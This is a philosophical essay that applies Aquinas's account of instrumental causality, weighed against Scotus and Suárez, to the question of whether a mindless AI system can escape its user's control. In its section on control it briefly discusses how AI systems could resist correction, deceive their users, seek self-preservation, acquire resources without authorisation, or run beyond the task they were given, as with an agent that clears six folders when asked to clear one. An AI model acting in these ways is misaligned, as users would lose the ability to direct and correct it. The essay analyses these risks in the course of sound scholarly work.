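# Instrumental causality in Aquinas and whether a mindless instrument can escape its user's control

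## Aquinas's distinction between user and tool, and the question it raises about AI

Instrumental causality is the kind of causing a tool does. When a carpenter makes a couch with an axe, the carpenter and the axe both act on the wood, but in different ways, and medieval philosophers built a theory around the difference. The best-known version belongs to Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar. His largest work, the *Summa Theologiae*, covers God, human action and the Christian sacraments in more than two thousand short articles.

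Aquinas holds that a tool acts only because a user moves it, but that it also contributes an action of its own, which the user could not have supplied without it. People who call artificial intelligence "just a tool" usually rely on the first claim, reasoning that a tool has no purposes and so whatever results from its use is attributable to the user. The second claim gets less attention, but it matters more when a tool's behaviour comes from an automatic training process and its own makers find that behaviour hard to inspect.

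### Causes, forms and ends

Following Aristotle, Aquinas recognised four sorts of cause. Matter is what a thing is made of. Form makes it the kind of thing it is. The efficient cause is the agent that produces or changes the thing, and the end is what the thing or the action is for. For a couch, these are the wood, the arrangement that makes the wood a couch, the carpenter, and rest. The carpenter's axe is also an efficient cause, but one subordinate to the carpenter.

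Form also gives a thing its characteristic powers. Fire heats because it is hot, and an axe cuts because it is sharp. A craftsman chooses matter to suit the form he wants. In Aquinas's example, he makes a saw from iron because iron can cut hard material, although the iron will also rust and lose its edge whether he wants it to or not. An artefact's form comes from outside it. Aristotle supposed, for the sake of argument, that an axe was a natural body with a soul, then withdrew the supposition. Aquinas's comment on this passage, which Sirridge (1997) discusses in *As It Is, It Is an Ax*, depends on the fact that an axe is not a natural body. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) likewise holds that AI systems, as artefacts, have no nature that directs them to their functions, because human craft imposes those functions from outside.

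For Aquinas, even things without minds have ends. In *De veritate*, his disputed questions on truth, he says that natural things tend towards what is good for them through a principle inside them, and that without it one could say only that something led them there. Knowing an end as an end is much rarer. It takes intellect, the power of understanding what things are and how means relate to ends, and will, the desire that follows this understanding. The will regards both ends and means. New Advent's *Question 18. Christ's unity of will*, an English text from the *Summa*, gives the example of a sick man who wants health for itself and medicine for the sake of health. Writers on AI safety would call taking the medicine an "instrumental goal", a goal that someone pursues as a means to another. The phrase is easy to confuse with "instrumental cause", which refers to a thing that acts rather than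 something aimed at.

### The axe, the couch and the leaden coin

Aquinas distinguishes user from tool in a discussion of the sacraments in the third part of the *Summa Theologiae*, question 62, article 1 (ST III q.62 a.1). An English translation is available as New Advent's *Question 62. The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*. Christian teaching held that baptism causes grace, a share in God's own life that the soul receives, and Aquinas had to explain what the water could contribute. Only God can give grace, and Augustine had held that an agent must be more excellent than the thing it acts on, but water is a body and the soul is not.

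Some theologians held that baptismal water does nothing to produce grace. God gives grace when a priest uses the water, just as a king might order a hundred pounds paid to anyone who presents a certain leaden coin. The coin does nothing to produce the money, which is paid only because the king wills it. Aquinas replies that such a coin is only a sign of the king's command, so on this view the sacraments would be only signs of grace, whereas he holds, on the authority of many saints, that they also cause it. This argument gives a reader who does not accept that authority no reason to give up the coin account of baptism. But the distinction Aquinas goes on to draw does not depend on that authority, because it applies to axes as well as to baptismal water.

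Aquinas says that a *principal cause* works by the power of its own form, and its effect resembles that form, as when fire, being hot, makes other things hot. An *instrumental cause* works only through the motion that a principal cause gives it, and the effect resembles the principal cause rather than the instrument. A finished couch resembles the art in the craftsman's mind, not the axe. God is therefore the principal cause of the grace given in baptism, because grace is a likeness of his nature, and the water is his instrument.

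An instrument produces an effect beyond its own power because a principal cause moves it. In the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Causality*, Masterson warns that producing an effect beyond one's own power is not enough to define an instrument, because in Catholic doctrine human beings perform supernatural acts that exceed their nature, and they do so as principal agents. An instrument differs in that it has no permanent power to produce the effect and produces it only insofar as something else moves it.

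The axe still contributes something of its own. It makes the couch only by cutting, which Aquinas calls its proper action, and it can cut because it is sharp. But it has the power to make couches only while the carpenter is wielding it. Frost, in *What is Instrumental Causation?*, explains why the theory needs both the instrument's proper action and the power it has from its user. A saw has no power of its own to build houses, yet it cut all the lumber, so it would be odd to deny it any part in the building.

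The leaden coin shows that a thing can be indispensable to a result, and people can hand it over on purpose to get that result, without its being an instrumental cause in Aquinas's sense. A password, similarly, opens an account because someone arranged that it should, not through any operation of its own. Later followers of Aquinas, known as Thomists, did find a looser category for such cases. Masterson lists paper currency as a "moral instrument", one that moves a principal cause by inducement. An AI program that drafts a letter is not a token like the coin or the password, because the wording depends on what the program computes.

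### Kinds of instrument

Aquinas sorts instruments by their connection to the agent and by how the agent moves them. A hand is a united instrument, and a stick is a separate one that the agent moves with the hand. A craftsman moves an axe or a saw by bodily movement alone, while a rider moves a horse through its appetite; Frost's example is a carrot. A lord moves his servant by a command, and the servant then acts by his own will, which is why Aquinas, borrowing from Aristotle, calls him an animate instrument.

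| How the agent moves it | Separate from the agent | United to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inanimate: by bodily movement only | axe, saw, stick | hand |
| Animate, with senses and appetite | horse under a rider | no example |
| Animate, with reason and will | servant; priest giving a sacrament | Christ's human nature, as instrument of his divinity |

The grid combines remarks from several places, and the hand fits it badly. The hand is living flesh, but it belongs in the same category as the axe because it has no appetite or will of its own by which anyone could persuade it. Aquinas also does not always use "living" and "lifeless" in the biological sense. In the text of question 64 on New Advent, he says that Christ works through good priests as living instruments and through wicked ones as lifeless instruments, because the wicked lack the bond of charity that would join them to him.

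In the same question, Aquinas writes that an inanimate instrument has no intention regarding the effect, and has instead the motion that the principal agent gives it. An animate instrument, such as a priest, also moves himself, since he moves his limbs by his will. His intention therefore matters, and he must intend to do what the Church does.

Elsewhere Aquinas says that a lifeless instrument does not act by itself at all and is merely moved by something else (quoted in French in Emery 2021, *La médiation du Christ Jésus*). This seems to contradict his doctrine that an axe has a proper action. The natural way to reconcile the two is to read "by itself" as a claim about what starts the action. An axe never starts cutting on its own, but once someone swings it, it cuts by its own sharpness.

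That reading fits the strict sense of "instrument", which Aquinas defines in *Question Twenty-Four* of *De veritate*. He is answering an objector who argues that God moves the human mind, that whatever moves while something else moves it is an instrument, and that instruments are not free. Aquinas separates two uses of the word:

- Strictly, an instrument is something that another thing moves without conferring on it any principle of that motion, as a carpenter moves a saw. Such an instrument has no freedom whatever.
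- Loosely, an instrument is anything that moves something while another thing moves it, whether or not it has a source of motion in itself. The human mind is an instrument of this sort, and it can still move itself.

Aquinas places two cases between the saw and the human mind. Heavy and light bodies have a principle of motion inside them, which they got from whatever produced them, but they do not move themselves. Animals move themselves, but by a natural judgment that they cannot examine. Bees, for example, are skilled at making honeycombs and nothing else. Only human beings can judge their own judgments. An instrument can therefore have an inner source of motion without being free or having a mind.

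### How a trained system gets its behaviour

A programmer who writes ordinary software writes the rules the machine follows. Developers of the large language models behind current chatbots instead start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run it on a huge body of text. Each time it predicts the next piece of text badly, an automatic procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training shift them again, using narrower examples or rewards for answers that people prefer. This process gives the model tendencies, called learned dispositions, that no one wrote as instructions.

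Developers also cannot identify those tendencies by inspecting the model's parameters, because a single parameter means nothing by itself and a given behaviour may depend on very many of them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that the strategies a model acquires in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The company was describing its own product while announcing tools for tracing some of the internal computations. THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) presented these tools as a rare glimpse inside the models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, says more broadly that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and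 behave as they do, a point quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

A carpenter can test an axe's edge with his thumb before he swings it. The nearest equivalent for a trained AI system is to try it on many cases and hope the untried cases are similar.

### Control, and three ways an instrument might escape it

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas explains use as applying a thing to an operation, so riding is the use of a horse and striking is the use of a stick. On this account, the user of an AI system is the person or organisation that puts it to work. The company that trained the system is its maker, and often not its user.

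In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even long discussions of loss of control seldom establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that are within reach and would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. A goal is one or more states of the world that someone desires. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because he could not have won reliably. Choosing goals includes changing them, so a person who can only carry through an old plan has lost part of his control.

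The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal, and the pair looks much like Aquinas's principal and instrument. But Chin and colleagues treat "desire" as a functional term. A company can want profit in their sense, and an AI system can count as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, without anyone having to show that it is conscious. Aquinas reserves intention in the full sense for things with intellect and will. Their definition is also wider than a question about tools requires, since a farmer who loses his harvest to hail has lost control of something he cares about even though his tools worked properly. A narrower definition is enough for instruments, namely that a user controls an instrument to the extent that he can reliably use it to reach his ends, and can change those ends and have the instrument follow the change.

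An instrument might slip out of this relation by having *unintended effects*, as when an axe glances off a knot and into the carpenter's shin. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. In both cases the user did not get what he intended, though the tool did not run away or fight back, and many people would hesitate to call this escape.

An instrument might also *run on*, acting after the user has stopped directing it or going beyond what he asked. An axe rarely does this, though its head can fly off the handle. Software agents, which carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each one, can do it easily. Someone might ask an agent to clear out one folder of old files, leave, and return to find that it has cleared out six.

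*Resistance*, in which the instrument works against the user's attempts to direct or correct it, is the alarming case. Horses throw their riders, and servants sometimes lose letters on purpose. For AI systems, Chin and colleagues report a set of warning signs that includes deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

An instrument can have stray effects without working against its user, and the reverse is also possible. The airline's chatbot would have stopped giving discounts as soon as someone switched it off. Another system might do exactly what its user first asked but block every later attempt to change the request, leaving him unable to set a new goal. Stray effects require only that results can differ from what the user intended, whereas "working against" someone sounds like the act of a thing with its own aim. According to Aquinas, an inanimate instrument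 has only the motion that its user gives it.

Can a mindless instrument escape its user's control in any of these ways and still be an instrument in Aquinas's sense?

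## What the user gives the instrument

An axe has the power to make a couch only while a carpenter is using it. Aquinas calls this its instrumental power. If that power is the carpenter's purpose at work in the steel, and nothing else is at work there, a mindless tool could hardly escape its user, because it could do only what he had put into it.

### A power that lasts as long as the motion

Aquinas sets out the idea in question 62, articles 3 and 4 (New Advent's translation), where he asks whether baptismal water contains grace and has any power to cause it. He lists some good objections. One is that grace is spiritual and water is a body, and a thing's powers flow from what it is, so water cannot have a power to cause grace. Another is that if God created such a power in the water anyway, it seems unfitting that something so excellent should vanish as soon as the baptism ended. The power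 also doesn't seem to fit any of the categories that Aristotelians used to classify whatever exists, such as substance or quality.

Aquinas answers by comparing the power to motion. A principal cause works of itself, so its power exists in it completely. An instrument depends on its user, and so does its power, which passes from one thing into another and never becomes complete. In the same way, when a man pushes a cart, the movement comes from him and takes place in the cart, which is always on its way somewhere while the movement lasts. God therefore does not have to create a lasting power in the water and then destroy it, because the power is there only while the water is being moved. Aristotelians classed a change under the same heading as its result, so a change of colour falls under quality because colours do. Aquinas classes instrumental power in the same way.

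Jean-Luc Solère gives a painter's brush as an example in a chapter of Calma's *Reading Proclus and the Book of Causes, Volume 3* (2022). The painter's skill is a lasting possession, but the brush shares in it only while he paints. Solère notes that Aquinas, in his early commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of his day, calls this passing way of existing an "intention". Aquinas compares it to colour in the air, which reaches the eye without colouring the air on the way. When he says that the carpenter's art is in the saw by way of intention, he means that the art is there in this passing way, not that the saw has an aim or carries the carpenter's.

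His other illustration, the voice, comes closer to that. A voice is only a sound, yet it can rouse a hearer's mind, and Aquinas says it has this power because it comes from a thought in the speaker's mind. The hearer ends up with a thought like the speaker's. Nobody learns what a carpenter had in mind by handling his axe, so the voice is Aquinas's best example for someone who believes that instruments carry their users' intentions. Speaking also resembles typing a request to an AI system.

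### The argument that an instrument only transmits

Question 64 has two passages that seem to reduce the instrument to a channel. In article 5 Aquinas asks whether a wicked priest can give a valid sacrament. He answers yes, in New Advent's translation, because an instrument acts by the power of whoever moves it. Any other form or power it has is accidental, meaning that it plays no part in the thing's work as an instrument. For example, a physician's body is the instrument of his soul, where his medical art is, and it is accidental whether that body is healthy or sickly. It is also accidental whether a water pipe is silver or lead.

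In Article 8, Aquinas requires the priest to intend what the Church does, because whatever is open to many uses needs something to direct it to one of them. People wash with water to get clean, for their health or for fun. The washer's intention, expressed in the words "I baptize thee", makes the washing a baptism.

Together with the couch that resembles the craftsman's art and not his axe, and the inanimate instrument that has motion in place of an intention, these passages yield an argument that Aquinas never puts in this form:

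1. An instrument, as an instrument, acts only through the motion that its user gives it.
2. The effect resembles what is in the user's mind, not the instrument.
3. Any form that the instrument has beyond what its use requires is accidental to it.
4. An inanimate instrument has no intention regarding the effect, and its user's motion takes the place of one.
5. So whatever an inanimate instrument does, as an instrument, it does by its user's power, after the pattern in his mind and for his purpose.
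6. An AI system without a mind is an inanimate instrument.
7. So an AI system without a mind transmits only its user's intention.

Premises 1 to 4 are close to Aquinas's words, and 5 follows from them fairly well. But 7 leaves out the phrase "as an instrument". Aquinas uses such phrases to pick out one aspect of what a thing does, and the same axe also cuts by its own sharpness. Premise 3 also supports less than it seems to. A pipe can carry water whether it is silver or lead, but lead dissolves into the water and may harm whoever drinks it. An "accidental" feature is irrelevant to the instrument's job, but it can still affect the result.

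Aquinas also chose his examples to defend a doctrine about grace. A priest's wickedness cannot spoil grace because the priest is not its source. A blunt axe, by contrast, makes a worse couch. Colton observes in *Aquinas and Poinsot (John of St. Thomas) on Instruments, Signs, and Teaching* that the quality of an instrument significantly affects what the principal cause achieves, and nothing in article 5 contradicts this.

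Few writers defend the argument as far as step 7. Davison, the Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford, comes nearest among those who apply Aquinas to machine learning. In *Tools are for the worker*, Davison (2024) defines an instrument partly as something that acts only because an agent moves it, and he treats human makers and users as primary. But in an interview for Christ Church, Oxford's *AI meets theology*, he credits Aquinas with a "warm and generous account of instruments". If we had to choose, we should say the sculptor carves the statue, but in a sense the chisel produces it too.

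### One effect, two whole causes

Aquinas explains how both can be true in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, which he wrote before the *Summa Theologiae*. In book III, chapter 70, he asks what is left for fire to do when it burns a log if God causes everything that happens. CCEL's English text of the chapter, *How the Same Effect is from God and from a Natural Agent*, gives three objections to attributing one effect to both. The first is that one action cannot come from two agents. The second is that if either agent is enough, the other is superfluous. The third is that if God produces the whole effect, nothing remains for the natural agent to produce.

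He answers the objection about one action by saying that the lower agent acts by the power of the higher one, which gives the lower agent its power, preserves that power or applies it to action. Just as the same action can come from an agent and from the power by which it acts, one effect can come immediately from both the lower and the higher agent. He answers the objection about superfluity by saying that God could do without natural causes but wanted, out of goodness, to let creatures be causes as well. His answer to the last objection matters most for tools. He says that God and the natural agent each produce the whole effect in different ways, just as people attribute the same effect wholly to the instrument and wholly to the principal agent.

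Solère explains this by distinguishing a total cause from a sufficient one. A total cause contributes to the whole of an effect but may be unable to produce it alone. A mason and a carpenter who build different parts of a house are only partial causes of it. A sculptor and his chisel are both total causes of a statue, because the sculptor directed the carving of every line and the chisel cut it, but neither is a sufficient cause.

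This breaks the argument. Its defenders tend to reason that since the result is wholly the user's, the tool added nothing, and Aquinas rejects the same inference in the case of God and nature. If the inference fails when the principal cause is omnipotent and also made the instrument, it can hardly succeed when the principal cause is a man with an axe. The same point makes it hard to say what percentage of an essay an AI system wrote, because the question assumes that user and tool divide the work between them like the mason and the carpenter.

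Aquinas points out a limit to the comparison. God gives natural things their powers and preserves them, but a workman often only sets his tool in motion, without giving it its form or preserving it. Joseph Rickaby, who translated the chapter, adds in a note that workmen do not usually make their own tools. Most people who use an AI system likewise neither make nor maintain it, and only set it to work.

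### Scotus's saw and his Greek

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Scottish Franciscan, denied that the passing power existed. Jerome of Montefortino later arranged passages from Scotus under Aquinas's headings, and Peter Simpson's translation, *Summa Theologica III q62. The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*, sets Aquinas and Scotus side by side.

Scotus finds it impossible that a form should come into existence in a saw every time a craftsman moves it and go out of existence every time he stops. He accepts that the saw gets an impulse from the craftsman's arm, but denies that it gets anything further from his art. He also argues that there is no time at which an instrument could acquire such a power. If it had the power before anyone used it, the power would not be passing. It cannot acquire the power when it is used either, because it must already be fit for use.

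Scotus raises another difficulty about the words of baptism, which take time to say. If one power belongs to all of them, it must pass from each syllable to the next as the sounds die away. If every syllable has its own, the early ones are gone before the effect occurs. His opponents had compared the last syllable to the last of many drops of water wearing away a stone, which acts by virtue of all the drops before it. Scotus replies that the earlier drops had already worked on the stone, whereas the earlier syllables leave nothing behind.

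Scotus's attack on the voice example is the most damaging. Suppose a man speaks Latin to another Latin speaker, then says the same words to a Greek who knows no Latin. The Greek understands nothing. If the sounds themselves had the power to cause the thought, they should have caused it both times. Scotus says that a hearer who knows the language recognises the sound, recalls what people have agreed it stands for, and thinks of the thing by means of what his own mind already contains.

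According to Scotus, a saw has only size, shape and movement from place to place, and none of these is an active force. He does not count even its hardness as one, since a soft lump would cut just as well if God kept it in the shape of a saw. In sawing, the craftsman pushes wood out of the place that the saw moves into. The sacraments, on his view, work much as the leaden coin does. They are reliable signs that God has undertaken to honour, and this gives them no new quality, just as a piece of money gains none when someone declares it the price of a thing.

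According to Solère's earlier article, *Duns Scotus versus Thomas Aquinas on Instrumental Causality* (2019), Scotus clearly separated artificial instruments from natural ones, a distinction Aquinas had not drawn strongly. Natural instruments include bodily organs and the qualities by which one substance acts on another, such as the heat of a fire. Scotus denied that a saw has any active force, but his reason does not extend to heat, which medieval physics counted as an active quality.

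A Thomist can answer the objection about the saw from Aquinas's own texts. Aquinas held that the art is present in the saw only as a destination is present in a journey, not as a complete form, so it is no stranger for it to start and stop than for the motion to do so. He would add that without this presence, the saw's motion explains why there are cuts in the wood but not why the cuts add up to a couch. Scotus can reply that the saw's route explains that, and the craftsman's arm determines the route. I do not see what a further power in the saw would add, and Scotus seems to have the better argument here. They agree that the mind directs the cutting but disagree about whether directed motion gives the tool anything besides motion.

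The best Thomist reply to the case of the Greek listener draws on the theory of signs by John of St Thomas, a seventeenth-century commentator on Aquinas also known as John Poinsot. As Colton reports it, he distinguished four causes of an act of knowing: the power that produces it, such as the eye or the understanding; the awareness itself; the object that someone is aware of; and the means that represents the object to the power, which he called the instrumental cause. On this view, spoken words present something to a mind, and the mind does the understanding, so a hearer who doesn't know the language shows only that the words had nobody to present anything to. This answer preserves the claim that words are instruments, but it concedes that much of what happens in a hearer comes from the hearer, and it does not restore the idea that a thought travels inside the sound.

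*The Sacraments In General*, a modern Thomist account, reports that all Thomists except Melchior Cano continued to teach that the sacraments cause grace as physical instruments.

### A tool that is ready before anyone uses it

Scotus's remark that an instrument must be fit before use describes a saw well, and a trained AI system even better, because the system's training is finished and its abilities are in place before the user arrives. Aquinas's theory covers such tools. Later in the *Summa*, in a passage that Solère quotes, he says that an instrument acquires its power in two ways, when it receives the form of an instrument and when the principal agent moves it towards an effect.

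In his disputed questions *De potentia* (on the power of God), Aquinas distinguishes four ways in which one thing can cause another's action. It can give the other thing its power, preserve that power, apply it, or use the thing as an instrument. Solère illustrates all four with a knife. The smith who forges it and the grinder who keeps it sharp are both, in a sense, causes of its cutting. Someone who slices bread with it applies a power it already has, and Solère holds that no passing form enters the knife in this case. Someone who engraves a name with it produces more than cuts, because the order of the cuts comes from his mind. Solère counts the knife as an instrument in the strong sense only in this last case. Aquinas himself mentions a knife for the third way and a carpenter's tool for the fourth, but Solère's interpretation makes sense of why he listed both ways.

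On this reading of Aquinas, the more a tool can do by its own form, the less its user gives it. When the effect lies within the tool's own power, the user supplies only the application, and there is no instrumental power of the kind question 62 describes. Scotus would say that this is true of every artificial tool. But he would not credit the tool with more of the effect, because he thinks that a saw has no force of its own and that the craftsman does the cutting through it.

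It is doubtful whether his reasoning covers a computer. He denied that a saw was active, because it has only size, shape and movement, and it stays still until someone pushes it. A running computer draws current and goes through millions of changes of state after one press of a key. People make computers, as they make saws, but a running computer works more like a fire. The Thomist Colton, following the Jesuit James Albertson, says that a fire can be a cook's instrument even if he did not start it, so long as he uses it for a result beyond what its own form could achieve. Solère makes the same point about a miller, who does not move the wind but harnesses it to grind his corn.

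If they are right, "motion" in the argument's first premise has to include harnessing something already active, so the premise no longer means that everything the instrument does began with its user. Davison's definition, on which an instrument acts only because an agent moves it to action, fits the chisel more easily than the wind.

### One typed request

Suppose a tenant types this to a language model: "Write to my landlord. The boiler has been off since Monday and I want it fixed by Friday." The model returns a courteous letter that gets both days right and ends by saying that the tenant would prefer not to involve the council.

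The program breaks the request into short pieces of text and turns them into numbers. It combines these with its parameters to work out how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the letter is finished. Ordinary use doesn't change the parameters. The request affects the computation only while it is running, and nothing of the request remains afterwards unless the company stores the conversation. The request's temporary effect is a fair modern analogy for Aquinas's passing power, with the parameters corresponding to the lasting form.

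Scotus would say that an input and a machine ready for it are enough, with no need for a third thing. He could also repeat his experiment with the Greek. If the tenant sent the same words to a copy of the program from before its training, when its parameters were still random, the tenant would get gibberish. But the program keeps the earlier words available while it processes the later ones, so Scotus's objection about syllables has no force here, and in that respect the request acts like drops on a stone.

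Aquinas's test of likeness sorts the contents of the letter better than either theory of power does. The letter mentions the landlord, the boiler, the two days and the demand for a repair because the request did. In these respects it resembles what the tenant had in mind, as a couch resembles the carpenter's art. He may also want the boiler fixed by Friday because his mother is coming to stay, but he did not type that, so it is missing from the letter. Aquinas considered a similar problem about baptism. An objector argued that nobody can know another person's intention, so nobody could be sure that a priest had really baptised him. Aquinas sided with those who hold that the words of the rite express the Church's intention, and that this is enough unless someone expresses a contrary intention. A language model likewise gets the tenant's words and not his state of mind, and the words have the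 meaning that English speakers give them.

The letter also contains things the tenant neither requested nor had in mind, such as its courtesy, the order of its paragraphs and the mention of the council. Water can serve for washing, health or amusement, and nothing in the water determines which, so Aquinas thought that someone's intention had to. The program, however, does select one letter from the many that would have satisfied the request. If the tenant sends the same request again, it may produce a different letter, since it usually picks each piece with some randomness. His intention was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference.

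A defender of the transmission argument can say that the tenant intended *a* suitable letter and that this intention covers the details, as a carpenter's intention to build a shed covers the position of each nail. This works for the order of the paragraphs, but less well for the threat to involve the council, which a person might want to consider before making. A carpenter also places each nail himself, whereas the tenant did not choose any of the letter's words.

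The line about the council is also a hard case for Aquinas's account of the voice, which he said can move a hearer's mind because it proceeds from a thought. The landlord may well telephone a plumber when he reads the line, although the tenant had no such thought when he made his request. That favours Scotus, who explained the effect by the reader's knowledge of the language. A Thomist could reply that the line descends from the thoughts of the many people whose letters of complaint were in the training data, or that the tenant makes it his own if he reads the draft and decides to leave the line in. The second reply is better, but it depends on the tenant reading the letter before he sends it.

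## What the instrument adds by its own form

The tenant did not ask for the letter to be courteous or to mention the council, so those features must have come from somewhere else, most obviously the program. Aquinas's account of an instrument's proper action leaves room for this idea, but he appears to rule it out in the same article.

### How an axe does and does not work by its form

In the main answer of question 62, article 1 (New Advent translation), Aquinas writes that an instrument "works not by the power of its form, but only by the motion" it gets from the principal cause. Later in the article, he says that an axe cuts because it is sharp, and sharpness is the axe's form.

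Aquinas answers a different question in each passage. In the main answer, he asks what makes the couch a couch. The axe's form cannot explain this, because nothing in the axe resembles a couch. Its sharpness explains why the wood is cut, but not why the pieces form a couch. In the later passage, he is defending the idea that water can act on a soul, so he needs to say what the water itself does.

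The axe cuts the wood and makes the couch in a single series of blows. The blows cut because the edge is sharp, and they make a couch because the carpenter knows how to make one. Baptism works the same way in Aquinas's account. The water cleanses the soul by washing the body, since body and soul make up one human being.

Aquinas goes on to say that the axe makes the couch *by cutting*, so he cannot mean that its form does nothing at all. Someone who thinks that an instrument only transmits its user's intention can still cite the word "only" in the main answer.

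### The smith and his fire

In question 19 of the third part of the *Summa* (New Advent's *The unity of Christ's operation*), Aquinas argues against early Christians who held that Christ had only one operation, or activity, and that it was divine. They reasoned that when a higher thing moves a lower one, the lower one's movements are just the higher one's actions. A man walks with his feet and touches with his hands, but one soul does both. In the same way, they thought, Christ's divinity moved his human nature, which therefore had no operation of its own. Applied to a user and a tool, their reasoning is very like the argument that an instrument only transmits.

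Aquinas replies that anything moved by another thing has two actions, one from its own form and one from its mover. Splitting wood is the axe's own action, and it belongs to the craftsman only insofar as he uses the axe. Making a bench is a single action that the craftsman and the axe share. Similarly, heating is the fire's own action, and it belongs to the smith only insofar as he uses the fire to heat iron.

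Aquinas concludes that wherever the mover and the thing it moves have different forms, they have different operations, even when they produce one result together. When Christ healed a leper by touching him, the healing was a divine operation and the touching a human one. Aquinas thinks his opponents can avoid this conclusion only by saying that Christ's human nature had no power of its own or that the two powers had merged into one, and he rejects both claims. Someone who denies that a tool has any operation of its own would likewise have to say that an axe's steel isn't really sharp, or that the axe and the carpenter have become one agent.

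In the same question, Aquinas explains most clearly how his two claims about form fit together. The action of an instrument *as an instrument* is not distinct from the principal cause's action, "yet it may have another operation, inasmuch as it is a thing".

His example of fire also rules out a weaker version of the transmission argument, in which a tool's form shapes the motion it receives but all the motion comes from the user. This is true of an axe, which does nothing until someone swings it, but a fire heats whatever is near it, whether or not the smith has put any iron in. Aquinas makes a similar point about the human body, which he regards as the soul's instrument. The body takes in nourishment, grows and falls downwards without obeying reason, so Aquinas counts these as operations distinct from the will's. If the will does not direct everything its own body does, we should not expect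 it to direct everything a separate tool does.

### Why an instrument has to contribute something

Aquinas has so far said that instruments have an action of their own, and in question 45 of the first part he argues that they must. He is asking whether God alone can create, which for him means bringing something into being out of nothing. The eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna had taught that God created a first immaterial being, which then created the next. Peter Lombard, author of the *Sentences*, thought that God could let a creature create as his minister. On both views a creature would be God's instrument in creating.

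Aquinas says that nothing can serve as an instrument in creation. In the English version *The Mode of the Emanation of Things from the First Principle*, an instrument shares in a higher cause's action only if it "contributes dispositively, through something proper to itself". To contribute dispositively is to prepare the material for the effect, as a saw prepares wood to be a bench by cutting it to size. If the saw did nothing of its own, there would be no reason to use it, or to use particular tools for particular jobs. But creation starts from nothing, so there is no material to prepare and nothing for an instrument to do.

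The remark about particular tools is the best evidence in Aquinas against the transmission argument, and it does not depend on his views about creation. To cut a plank, a carpenter picks up a saw and not a sponge. If tools only passed on their users' intentions, a sponge would do just as well. The ceremonies that Bernard of Clairvaux mentions in a sermon, which Aquinas's opponents in question 62 quoted in support of the leaden coin, are different. A canon receives his office by means of a book, an abbot by means of a staff and a bishop by means of a ring. The Church could exchange the ring and the book without loss, because they confer office by convention, whereas a saw cuts because of its form.

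In *Whether There Can Be an Instrument of Creation*, the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) considers the objection to this argument that some instruments do not prepare anything. His example comes from the psychology of his day, which held that the mind forms a general concept with the help of an image supplied by the senses. Many philosophers thought that the image contributes to the concept directly, without first preparing the mind to receive it.

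Suárez answers that an instrument can also contribute by being a "determinant" of the principal cause's action. The mind forms the concept, but the image determines which concept it forms, so that an image of a horse leads to the concept of a horse. His English translator contrasts this with a case in which God decrees that the next time Sam raises his arm, a new human being will come into existence out of nothing. Nothing about raising an arm makes a human being the appropriate result, and God could just as easily have decreed a kangaroo.

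In baptism, the priest's intention settles what the water is for. With Suárez's determinant, the instrument instead influences what the user ends up doing. Ordinary work involves both kinds of influence. The carpenter's purpose determines that the wood will become a bench rather than firewood, and the saw determines that its edges will be straight.

Suárez also restricts the argument to natural instruments, which are suited to their effects by their own nature. He thinks that when God uses water to give grace, the water contributes nothing through its own power, and God could give the grace without it. Aquinas disagrees, since he makes the water's washing part of the explanation. If Suárez is right, some instruments add nothing of their own, but only God can use them. His translator observes in a note that a carpenter, unlike God, relies on what his tools can naturally do.

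### What the user governs, and whether guns are neutral

A user therefore decides whether to pick up a tool, what to apply it to and what for, but the tool's form determines what he can do with it. Even a skilled user cannot cut a clean edge with a blunt saw. Aquinas says in the *Summa Theologica* that a principal agent produces an imperfect effect if his instrument is not also in good condition.

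The tool's form also determines many of its unintended effects. Suárez, in *Types of Efficient Causes*, distinguishes two kinds of effect that an agent doesn't intend. Some have no connection with the action, as when a man digging a hole finds treasure. Others are connected by nature with the intended effect, as when making one thing destroys another. Suárez says that we can have scientific knowledge of the second kind. For example, nobody saws in order to make sawdust, but anyone who understands saws knows that sawing will produce it.

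The American slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" seems to deny that a tool's form matters in this way. Stevenson, in *Aquinas on Whether Guns Kill People*, concludes that when someone kills with a gun, the person and the gun are both true causes of the death. He grants that a gun has no intentions, good or evil. But just as an axe makes the craftsman's blow heavy and sharp, a gun makes an attack deadlier than it would have been with, in his example, a rubber chicken. He thinks the slogan persuades people because they naturally but mistakenly infer that instruments are neutral until someone uses them, since a spatula left on its own never makes an omelette and a rifle left on its own never kills anyone.

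Stevenson illustrates what he means by a weapon's form entering into what its user does with two attacks on schools on 14 December 2012. In Connecticut, a man with a semi-automatic rifle killed twenty children and six members of staff. In central China, a man with a knife injured 22 children and killed none. The attacks differed in many ways besides the weapon, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in outcome was due to the rifle.

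Stevenson makes one slip in calling the shooter the "efficient" cause and the gun the "instrumental (or 'formal') cause". Aquinas divides efficient causes into principal and instrumental ones, so on his account the gun is an efficient cause too. Correcting this helps Stevenson, because it means the gun does part of the killing rather than merely affecting how it is done.

A defender of the slogan could say that it is about blame and quote Aquinas, who in discussing killing under orders cites the remark that a sword is "merely the instrument to him that wields it". But someone can accept that only the swordsman is to blame and still think that fewer people would have died if he had been holding a stick. Calling a gun "neutral" hides this difference, because a gun has no purpose of its own but does affect what happens.

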